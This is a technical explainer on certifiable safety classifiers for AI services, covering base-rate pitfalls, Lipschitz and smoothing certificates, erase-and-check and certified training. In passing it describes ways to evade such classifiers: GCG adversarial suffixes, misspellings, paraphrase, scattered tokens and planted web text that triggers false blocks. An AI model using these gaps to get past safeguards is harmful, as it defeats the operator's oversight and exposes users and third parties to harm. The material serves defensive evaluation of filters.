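# The accuracy cost of certifiable safety classifiers and who bears it

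## What a certifiable safety classifier is

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's output, as harmful or benign, so that the operator can block it or send it to review. The classifier is certifiable if a program can prove, for a given input, that no alteration of a stated kind would change the label. The alteration might be a swapped word or a small shift in the numbers that represent the text. Developers usually obtain such proofs by training the classifier differently, which often makes it worse at labelling unaltered text. The classifier then misses some harmful requests that used to be stopped, or blocks some harmless ones that used to get through. The size of this loss and who bears it depend first on what the classifier does and what the proof covers.

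### Where the classifier sits

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable public models, for a restricted biology task, or when the model produces a harmful output. When a classifier detects either, the service sends the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a classifier.

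Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a probe (a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the internal activations the main model already produces) screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and answer together. Many false alarms are tolerable at the probe stage because a flag there triggers a second check, not a refusal. OpenAI also combines classifiers with refusals trained into the model and with detection of abuse after the fact, and it equipped some GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. OpenAI tells developers that a flag may lead it to delay an answer while further checks run, return an error, or cut off a user or a whole organisation.

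A proof about one classifier in such a chain covers only that classifier's verdict, not what the whole service finally does.

### Why accuracy misleads

Harmful requests are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 0.05% rate, a classifier should flag 500 of every million messages. The table gives the counts for four hypothetical classifiers on that traffic. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and accuracy is the share of all inputs that it classifies correctly.

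| Classifier | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 500 | 0 | none | 99.950% |
| Recall 90%, false-alarm rate 1% | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4.3% | 98.996% |
| Recall 90%, false-alarm rate 0.1% | 450 | 50 | 1,000 | 31.0% | 99.895% |
| Recall 60%, false-alarm rate 0.1% | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 23.1% | 99.880% |

The classifier that flags nothing has the highest accuracy. Between the last two rows, missed harms rise from 50 to 200, while accuracy falls by 0.015 percentage points, a difference that rounding would hide in most evaluations. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) explains that when most cases are benign, the many correct negatives keep accuracy high however much risk the classifier misses.

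Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common harm is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defence against deception, which stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of benign interactions pass. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% if one in a thousand is. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, so they are better for comparing classifiers.

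The share of harmful texts a classifier catches and the share of harmless texts it flags have to be read together. A classifier gives each text a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B, an open language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier, on public safety benchmarks in two modes: answering directly, or writing out its reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy, but when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of benign texts, the classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards the extremes, so wrong flags had near-certain scores and a stricter threshold could no longer separate them from correct ones. Neither mode involved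 certificates, but comparing a certified classifier with an ordinary one by accuracy alone risks missing the same kind of difference.

### Perturbation sets and certificates

Small edits that keep a text's meaning can change a model's verdict on it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) collects earlier evidence of this from other text models and observes that work on safety classifiers has paid less attention to whether verdicts stay consistent under such edits. The usual check is red-teaming, in which testers attack the classifier themselves. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that this shows only that the attacks tried have failed and cannot guarantee that others would fail.

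A certificate is a proof that the classifier's verdict on a given input stays the same under every alteration in a stated set, called the perturbation set. It therefore covers every possible attack in that set, not just the attacks someone has tried. If a single number can measure the size of an alteration, the certified radius is the size up to which the certificate holds.

The size of a change to an image might be measured as the total change in pixel values. Text has no obvious equivalent. Kezins and colleagues call finding a workable and meaningful definition of "nearby" for sequences of words an open problem. One substitute is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, but a short distance may not correspond to a small change in meaning.

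### The Lipschitz certificate

The simplest certificate needs two quantities. Suppose the classifier computes one score F(x) for an input x, and labels x harmful when the score is above zero and benign when it is below. The margin is the distance between the score and the point at which the verdict changes, here |F(x)|. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input, so that for any two inputs x and x′

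|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them.

Let x′ be an altered version of x that gets the opposite verdict. Its score lies on the other side of zero, so the two scores differ by at least |F(x)|. They differ by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, by the inequality above. Hence |F(x)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, and the size of the alteration, ‖x − x′‖, is at least |F(x)|/L. Any smaller alteration leaves the verdict unchanged, so the certified radius is |F(x)|/L.

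If L = 2, a request with a score of 3 has a certified radius of 1.5, and one with a score of 0.2 has a radius of 0.1. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0 to −1, the first request's margin grows to 4 and its radius to 2. But the radius of a benign request with a score of −3 shrinks from 1.5 to 1, and benign requests that score between −1 and 0 become false alarms.

The margin alone does not guarantee any radius. If every score is multiplied by ten, the margin of the first request becomes 30, but L becomes 20 and the radius is still 1.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on this family of methods, points out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and lose it within a far smaller distance.

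Some classifiers compute a separate score for each label. With two labels, F is the difference between the two scores, and the earlier argument still applies. With more than two, the margin is the top score minus the runner-up. If L limits how far the whole list of scores can move, measured in Euclidean distance, the radius is margin / (√2 · L), because the top score can fall while the runner-up rises. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives this formula, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) extends it to other ways of measuring distance.

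L is hard to determine. A neural network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so three layers with constants 2, 3 and 2 give a bound of 12. The true value may be much lower, because the change that one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. If the true value were 3, a margin of 3 would justify a radius of 1, but the bound of 12 justifies only 0.25. Brau and colleagues report that for ordinarily trained networks the product is typically so far above the true value that the certified radii are small. Developers therefore tend to build each layer with a constant of 1 and train for large margins. A certificate then takes no more computation than the verdict, which is a single pass through the network.

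This method works poorly for language models. Most of them are transformers, whose attention layers multiply the input by itself, and no finite L holds for such layers over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, a common design for images. Kezins and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying only the last step of a safety classifier, after the transformer has condensed the text into one vector. The proof then covers shifts of that vector, but does not establish which edits to the text would produce them.

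Other certificates do not use a Lipschitz constant. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound through each layer to enclose every score that an altered input could receive. These bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. It works with any model, but the guarantee is probabilistic and each classification requires running the model many times.

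### Robust, certifiable and correct

Brau and colleagues argue that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A classifier is robust at an input if small alterations to the input do not change its verdict. It is certifiable if a program can prove this. Someone could train a model on enough altered examples to make it very hard to fool and still have no way to prove that it is robust.

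A linear classifier, by contrast, scores an input with a weighted sum, F(x) = w · x + b. Its Lipschitz constant L is exactly the length of the weight vector w, and |F(x)|/L is the exact distance from x to the nearest point where the verdict changes. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, L is 5. The input (1, 1) scores 2 and has a radius of 0.4, while the input (1, 0.51) scores 0.04 and has a radius of 0.008. Every input off the boundary gets a certificate, but many of the certified radii may be too small to be useful.

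For more complicated models, the certified radius is a lower limit on the true radius, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists. Suppose a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 unaltered harmful requests, and 600 of those 900 are certified at the chosen radius. Its clean recall is 90%, and its certified recall, the share of harmful inputs that are both flagged and certified, is 60%. An attacker may or may not be able to disguise the 300 requests that are flagged but not certified.

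A certificate also shows only that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. With L = 2, a harmful request that scores −3 is missed, and a valid certificate guarantees that every alteration of size below 1.5 will be missed too. The classifier in the first row of the table is the extreme case. It gives every input the same negative score, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and each of its verdicts is certified at any radius, yet it never catches anything. The share of inputs with a certificate is therefore a poor basis for choosing which classifier to buy. Certified recall avoids this problem because it counts only harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and some methods issue certificates only for the verdict "harmful".

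To certify that a classifier is correct, one would need to know which inputs are truly harmful. Kezins and colleagues approximated this with labelled examples. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the final vectors of 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew boxes around these vectors and computed the classifier's lowest score in each box. A score above the threshold would prove that the classifier flags every point in the box, but no box met this condition for any of the three models.

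This result shows that a proof failed. It doesn't establish that there are 10,000 ways past the filter, and whether an attacker could exploit the gap remains open. The boxes match "toxic" only loosely. In a check on texts left out of the construction, the single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the toxic texts, and the box for GPT-2 contained many benign ones. The researchers also could not turn a failing point back into a sentence.

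### Three meanings of "stability"

So far, "stable" has meant that a score changes little when the input changes. The word has two other technical meanings in the same literature, neither of which provides a certificate.

A recurrent model reads a text step by step and carries an internal state from one step to the next. Engineers call it stable if its state does not amplify disturbances. If each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.9, about 12% of it is left after twenty steps; if each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. A stable model can still react strongly to a small change in its input. If its new state is half the old state plus 100 times the new input, disturbances to the state halve at each step, but any change in the input changes the state by 100 times as much.

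In learning theory, a training procedure is stable if replacing any one training example barely changes the resulting model. Theorists use this to argue that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. A procedure that ignored its data and always returned the same very steep scoring function would be perfectly stable, but that function's certified radii would be tiny. A vendor's claim that a classifier is "stable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what stays the same and under what changes.

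### Who can bear the cost

When certification makes a classifier less accurate or slower, three kinds of people can bear the loss. The available figures come from classifiers without certificates, but they show where each kind of loss appears.

Missed content harms people who may never have used the service, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a weapon. It can also harm users, such as those considering suicide. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Victims outside the service will seldom learn that a classifier missed something, so the operator cannot rely on complaints to find these errors.

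Benign users bear the false alarms, some more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's first system of this type, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of much harder questions. Users with advanced but legitimate questions were thus the most likely to be blocked. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at equal robustness, which suggests that some false alarms come from limited capability. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting this to frustrate legitimate users, and later cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Users are also charged for some blocked requests.

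The operator pays for computation and review. Anthropic's first system added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. Its successor adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Review costs grow with the number of false alarms. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts, and one with a rate of 1.5% sends 750. Randomized smoothing would add to computing costs because it runs the classifier many times for each verdict, whereas a Lipschitz certificate adds almost nothing after training.

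The operator can also change who bears the loss by moving the classifier's threshold, without retraining. A lower threshold protects some of the people whom missed content would harm but blocks more benign users, and a higher one does the reverse.

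## Choosing what the guarantee covers

Before training a certifiable classifier, its developer has to decide which alterations the certificates should cover and whether to certify one verdict or both. Covering more alterations takes more computation or lowers accuracy further, and certifying both verdicts is harder than certifying one.

Much of the research on certificates concerns images, where an attacker wants a change too small for people to notice. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) argues that requiring small changes makes little sense for requests to an AI system, because the attacker has no human reader to deceive. The attacker can use any wording that gets the answer. A certificate, however, covers only texts that are close, in some stated sense, to a text the classifier already flags. The table lists five meanings of "close".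 Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model reads.

| Perturbation set | What a certificate covers | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of the embedding | Small changes in the numbers that represent the text | Insert or delete a word, which can change most of those numbers |
| Synonym swaps | Every combination of the listed synonyms | Misspell a word, add a sentence, use a word that is not listed |
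| A number of edits | Any insertions, deletions and replacements up to that number | Rephrase or translate the request |
| Added tokens | Any added text up to a set length | Change the words of the request itself |
| Regions of internal activations | Every point in a region drawn around known harmful texts | Find a wording that falls outside the region |

### Embedding shifts and synonym swaps

Embedding shifts are the closest counterpart to changes in an image, so methods developed for images carry over to them most easily. However, it is hard to know what a radius means in terms of words. Suppose a model represents a text as a list of embeddings, one per word. Replacing a word changes one entry, but inserting a word near the start moves every later word along by one place, so almost every entry changes.

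*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tried to solve this for ordinary text classifiers. It describes synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion as combinations of moved positions and changed embeddings, and applies randomized smoothing with a different kind of noise for each. It reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news and review datasets. But according to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), methods that add noise to embeddings and permute them typically fail to cover even a single edit. A buyer offered a radius in embedding space should therefore ask which specific edits it covers.

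Synonym certificates start from a list of permitted replacements. If each of ten words has five synonyms, an attacker can write 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the sentence. Interval bound propagation covers them all at once by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain that the list must be short because, if any word could replace any other, the box at each position would enclose the whole vocabulary and the proof would have to hold for every sentence of that length. The method also assumes a fixed number of positions, so it can't cover insertions or deletions.

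Simple edits outside the synonym list can substantially lower a classifier's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which reordering words lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 15.4% on average. Their own framework covers reordering but not misspellings or the rewriting of whole sentences. They argue that a spell checker can correct misspellings and that rewriting a sentence tends to change its meaning. Neither reason is reassuring for a safety classifier, because the AI system behind it can often interpret misspelt requests, and an attacker can try many rewordings until one gets a useful answer.

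### A number of edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Writing "p0is0n" for "poison" takes two edits. A certificate for two edits covers this and every other two-edit change, and it doesn't require a list of permitted words.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the Lipschitz certificate to this distance. Their method, LipsLev, limits how much the gap between two scores can change per edit, and training keeps that limit at 1. The certified radius is again the margin divided by the limit, now rounded down, so a margin of 2.6 covers two edits. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was correct and certified for 38.80% of texts at one edit and 13.93% at two. The method works only for convolutional classifiers, not for the transformers that most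 safety classifiers use.

Randomized smoothing has no such restriction and can cover more edits. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that deletes tokens at random and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on what is left, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text classifiers with more than two labels. Deletion alone also covers insertions and replacements, because two texts can become identical once the tokens that differ are deleted.

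The arithmetic for replacements is short. Let p be the probability of deleting each token, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of the original text that the classifier calls harmful. An attacker replaces r tokens. With probability pʳ, the procedure deletes all of them, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original. The share of "harmful" votes on the altered text is therefore at least

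μ − (1 − pʳ).

The attack cannot change a "harmful" verdict if the bound μ − (1 − pʳ) exceeds one half, where μ is the share of copies of the original that get a "harmful" vote, p is the deletion rate and r is the number of replacements. With p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and three replacements, the bound is 0.95 − 0.271 = 0.679, so the certificate holds. Even if every copy of the original gets a "harmful" vote, pʳ must exceed one half. This allows at most six replacements at a deletion rate of 90%, three at 80% and none at 50%.

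Short requests suffer most from this. The harmful prompts that Kumar and colleagues used average about 16 tokens, so deleting 90% would leave fewer than two. Huang and colleagues observe that longer texts tolerate higher deletion rates, and their method adjusts the rate to the length. On four text-classification tasks, it increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that increase corresponds to only about five extra edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of covered texts by a million or more.

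None of these results comes from a safety classifier. Paraphrase also remains outside the certificates, since a full rewording can change nearly every token.

### Added tokens and erase-and-check

Some attacks leave the harmful request intact and add text to it. An algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) automatically searches for strings to add, which look like nonsense. Kumar and colleagues used it against a small safety classifier based on the language model DistilBERT. Adding twelve tokens reduced the classifier's detection rate on harmful test prompts from 100% to zero.

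Their defence, erase-and-check, can wrap around any safety classifier, which they call the filter. To guard against text added at the end, it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses the largest number of added tokens to cover, d.
2. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d.
3. The procedure flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

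Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends six tokens. If d is at least 6, one of the versions omits exactly those six. That version is P, so the filter flags it and the attack fails, whatever the tokens are. For any set of harmful requests, certified recall is therefore at least as high as the filter's clean recall, and the operator can calculate the guarantee without running any attacks. If the filter is randomized, the same argument applies to its probability of flagging P.

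With Llama 2, a 2023 language model, as the filter, the procedure certified 92% of 520 harmful prompts and passed 97% of 520 benign ones, for suffixes of up to 20 tokens. With the DistilBERT classifier, it certified 100% of 120 harmful prompts and passed 98% of 120 benign ones. These results test safety classifiers directly, but the prompts were easy to classify. The harmful ones state their purpose openly, and the benign ones, which ChatGPT wrote, ask about topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie. Even so, a 97% pass rate would mean 30,000 false alarms per million benign requests.

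More checks produce more false alarms because a benign prompt must pass every one. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of fragments, independently of each other, then 21 checks would produce a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, and 531 checks a rate of 41%. Fragments of one prompt resemble each other, so the real increase should be slower. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on benign prompts fell as the number of checks grew, especially with Llama 2. To counter this, they trained DistilBERT on shortened benign prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. That instruction keeps fragments from triggering the filter, but it probably lets through some vaguely worded harmful requests.

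The guarantee covers only requests that the filter already catches, so a category that the filter misses gets no protection. Suppose a test set has 900 requests of common kinds, of which the filter flags 882, and 100 of a rare kind, of which it flags 38. Clean recall, and therefore the guaranteed minimum for certified recall, is 92% overall but 38% for the rare kind. If the filter flagged none of the rare requests, an attacker would not need a suffix. Raising d does not help, because it only extends the guarantee to longer additions to requests that the filter already catches.

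The number of checks rises steeply when the added text can appear somewhere other than the end of the prompt. For a 16-token request with 20 added tokens, 21 checks suffice if the additions are at the end. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the procedure must try every run of up to 20 tokens, which takes 531 checks. If they may be scattered, it must try every subset of up to 20 tokens, which takes about 55 billion. For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to d for suffixes, (nd)ᵏ for k separate blocks, and nᵈ for scattered tokens. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, the average time per prompt was 0.30 seconds for a block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it was 0.32 seconds for up to two, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens, so an operator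 might reasonably decide not to cover this case.

A faster variant checks only a random 30% of each prompt's shortened versions. In tests, it caught more than 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes, in under 0.03 seconds each. But it gives up the certificate, because the version with exactly the attack text removed may not be in the sample. The operator then knows only how the classifier performed against GCG.

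Erase-and-check also offers no protection against a request that the attacker has reworded, translated or split across several messages. The guarantee does not cover additions longer than d tokens, and the same number of tokens covers different amounts of text in different languages.

### Certificates for one verdict

Erase-and-check certifies only the verdict "harmful". Kumar and colleagues think the opposite attack, making a harmless request look harmful, is implausible because users are unlikely to try to get their own requests rejected. This is true if the user writes everything the classifier reads. But Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 also read search results and files, so someone else could plant text on a web page to get other people's requests blocked. A one-sided certificate does not cover these false alarms, so an operator whose system reads outside material has to test for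 them separately.

In return, one-sidedness gives a much stronger guarantee against evasion. Kumar and colleagues compared their rule, under which one flagged version is enough for a "harmful" verdict, with a majority vote over the same versions. With d = 20, the majority vote can certify suffixes of at most 10 tokens, while erase-and-check covers all 20. *RS-Del*'s adjustable thresholds allow a choice between these extremes. In the earlier example with a 90% deletion rate, requiring only 10% of the votes for a "harmful" verdict would raise the maximum number of replacements covered from six to 21. Every benign text that received more than 10% "harmful" votes would then be a false alarm.

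*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier with the asymmetry built into the network. The classifier transforms the input x with a simple function φ that has a known Lipschitz constant. It then computes a score g(φ(x)), where g is convex, so its graph curves upwards or is straight. A positive score means "harmful", or whichever label needs protection.

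A convex function never falls below any of its tangents. At a harmful input, the tangent therefore gives a lower limit on the score everywhere else, and the verdict cannot change before the tangent reaches zero. This yields the certified radius

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖\*),

where Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ, ∇g is the slope of g, and ‖·‖\* measures that slope in the way that matches the chosen distance. For a one-dimensional example, let φ leave the input unchanged and let g(x) = x² − 1. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The verdict actually changes at x = 1, a distance of 2 away. The function x² has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the usual certificate would fail here, but the slope at one point is enough. For a benign input, the tangent gives no upper limit on the score, which is why the certificate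 works in one direction only.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the design on three pairs of image classes and on malware files represented as images, but not on text. When they measured alterations by the total change in pixel values, the design's certified radii matched or exceeded those of every competing method. On malware, the radii were about a hundred times larger than those from randomized smoothing. Computing a malware certificate took 0.003 seconds, compared with about 112 seconds for smoothing. For two other ways of measuring distance, the radii were comparable to competitors' but not the largest.

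In the malware result, each pixel is one byte of the file, so a radius of r covers changes to any r bytes. But Pfrommer and colleagues warn that reordering unrelated instructions changes many bytes without changing what the program does, so they expect the result to have little immediate practical effect. A paraphrase would pose the same problem for text.

Convexity also restricts what the classifier can learn. Without the transformation φ, the benign inputs must form a convex region, so any point between two benign inputs is benign too. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that a network of this kind could separate all the cat and dog images in their training set, but the one they trained without φ classified only 73.4% of them correctly. Whether benign and harmful requests can be separated in this way is untested.

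Their comparisons also do not show how the method would perform at the thresholds that safety classifiers need. The comparisons use thresholds that give equal accuracy on both classes, but a classifier that screens mostly benign traffic needs a very low false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold to achieve this also shrinks the certified radius of every harmful input. An operator would need to know the certified recall at the intended false-alarm rate.

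### Regions of internal activations

With the boxes described earlier, Kezins and colleagues avoided measuring distances between texts altogether. The last layer of each classifier computes z = w · x + b and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with a function that always increases. The lowest score in a box therefore occurs where z is lowest. If the box allows the i-th coordinate to range from lᵢ to uᵢ, that lowest value is

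z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The sum is lowest when each coordinate with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each coordinate with a negative weight is at the top. With weights (2, −1), b = −1, and ranges of 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, the minimum is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27. At a threshold of 0.5, the box therefore contains a safety hole, a point inside the harmful region that the classifier would pass. The calculation is exact and takes one step per coordinate.

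All three toxicity classifiers had such holes. The boxes that enclosed all 10,000 toxic texts were certain to fail because they contained texts the classifiers already missed. Some of these texts scored as low as 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama-3.1-8B, well below any threshold in the study. Ordinary testing on unaltered texts would have revealed those failures.

The second method replaces the boxes with probabilities. Kezins and colleagues fitted one or more bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors and calculated coverage, the share of the modelled distribution that scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed harms and false alarms, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. With a more cautious threshold, set at the lowest score of any toxic text in a test sample, BERT's coverage rose to 100%.

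The price of that increase follows from the recall and precision they report for 100 toxic and 100 benign texts.

| Classifier | Threshold | Coverage | Clean recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Best balance (0.48) | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | Cautious (0.13) | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | Best balance (0.37) | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | Cautious (0.15) | 98% | 100% | 83% |
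| Llama-3.1-8B | Both (0.80) | 80% | 100% | 3% |

BERT reaches full coverage only by flagging 59 of 100 benign texts, up from 6. No operator could run a general service with that many false positives. The samples are small, but a nearly tenfold increase is hard to attribute to chance.

Coverage is also a poor basis for ranking the classifiers. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the balanced threshold, yet it has the lowest recall and the most false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B has lower coverage but caught every toxic text in the sample with three false alarms. Even BERT's 100% coverage is not literal, because at least one known toxic text scored 0.070, below the cautious threshold of 0.13. Coverage describes a fitted distribution and does not certify any individual request against alteration.

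These results do not measure the cost of certified training either, because Kezins and colleagues trained all three classifiers normally and verified only the last layer. Kinds of harm absent from the sample, such as help with self-harm or biological weapons, have no region and thus no certificate.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Some guarantees depend on how attacks behave as well as on their size. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a language model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) write in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption rarely holds in practice. They instead allow an altered attack to succeed with some small probability, and use measured success rates to calculate how often the defence will work. This is more realistic, but new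 attacks may succeed at different rates from those measured for old ones. Erase-and-check needs no such assumption because its proof holds for any added text within the limit.

The software that computes a certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a widely used method for images, which found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius within which attacks succeeded. One common source of error is estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant with a procedure that approaches it from below. If the procedure stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large. Buyers should ask whether the vendor's constant is a proven upper limit or just an estimate. They should also attack some certified inputs within their stated radius, because a single successful attack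 would show that the certificate is invalid.

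## What certified training does and what it costs on average

Brau and colleagues compare two image networks on the same photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but an alteration with a Euclidean size of about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. The other network, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Certified training produces such radii by making scores change slowly as the input changes. The classifier can then no longer rely on faint details of the input, some of which help it choose the correct label. Nearly all measurements of the resulting loss of accuracy come from image classifiers. These measurements include clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that it labels correctly with a certificate at a stated radius.

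### Lipschitz-limited layers with a margin loss

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. If the matrix triples one coordinate and halves another, the constant is 3. Dividing the matrix by 3 lowers the constant to 1, but the second coordinate then shrinks to a sixth, and after a few such layers it is nearly zero. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

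Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them. A penalty during training can pull each matrix towards orthogonality, but the result is only approximate. Alternatively, a formula can turn any set of free parameters into an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

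W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V holds the free parameters. It describes a mirror. With V = (1, 0)ᵀ, for example, W flips the sign of the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. They call the resulting network BRONet. The third way is to let the training algorithm move only from one orthogonal matrix to another, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) do in *LipNeXt*.

Between layers, ordinary networks often apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so discards part of the signal. Lipschitz-limited networks usually sort pairs of values instead, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some entries. Both operations preserve the vector's length.

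A network built this way has a known constant, but its margins may still be tiny. The margin loss enlarges them. For a classifier with one score F and Lipschitz constant L, a simple version is

loss = max(0, Lε − yF(x)),

where ε is the target radius and y is +1 for a harmful input and −1 for a benign one. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, a harmful request that scores 0.7 adds nothing to the loss. One that scores 0.2 adds 0.3, although the classifier labels it correctly, and one that scores −0.1 adds 0.6. Removing two shortfalls of 0.3 therefore lowers the loss as much as correcting the missed request. Training can leave that request misclassified if this gives others a wider margin, and clean accuracy then falls.

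The target radius ε is the main setting that trades clean accuracy for certified radius. Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Many designs use a smoother loss with a second setting, the temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more.

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every example a large margin, especially on a large dataset. Their loss therefore puts less weight on examples whose margins are already large. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284 in Euclidean distance and slightly improved clean accuracy. The choice of loss affects which inputs are protected as well as the total amount of protection.

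### Interval bound propagation

IBP applies the box calculation described earlier for a classifier's last layer to every unit of a network. To find a unit's lowest value, it multiplies positive weights by the lower bounds of their inputs and negative weights by the upper bounds.

Suppose a network has two ReLU units and its score is the first unit's output minus the second's. Its input is (1, 0.5), and each coordinate can move by up to 0.1.

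| Quantity | Unaltered value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit: x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Second unit: x₁ − 2x₂, after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

The true lowest score is 0.3, so no permitted alteration changes the "harmful" verdict. IBP gives a lower bound of 0, which is too low to certify that verdict. It combines the first unit's lowest value, at (0.9, 0.6), with the second unit's highest value, at (1.1, 0.4), although no single input can be at both points. This is why IBP's bounds loosen in deeper networks.

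IBP training repairs the problem by changing the network. For each training example, it does the following:

1. It computes the lower and upper bounds of the score.
2. It replaces the score with the less favourable bound, which is the lower one for a harmful example and the upper one for a benign example.
3. It calculates the usual classification loss from that bound and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

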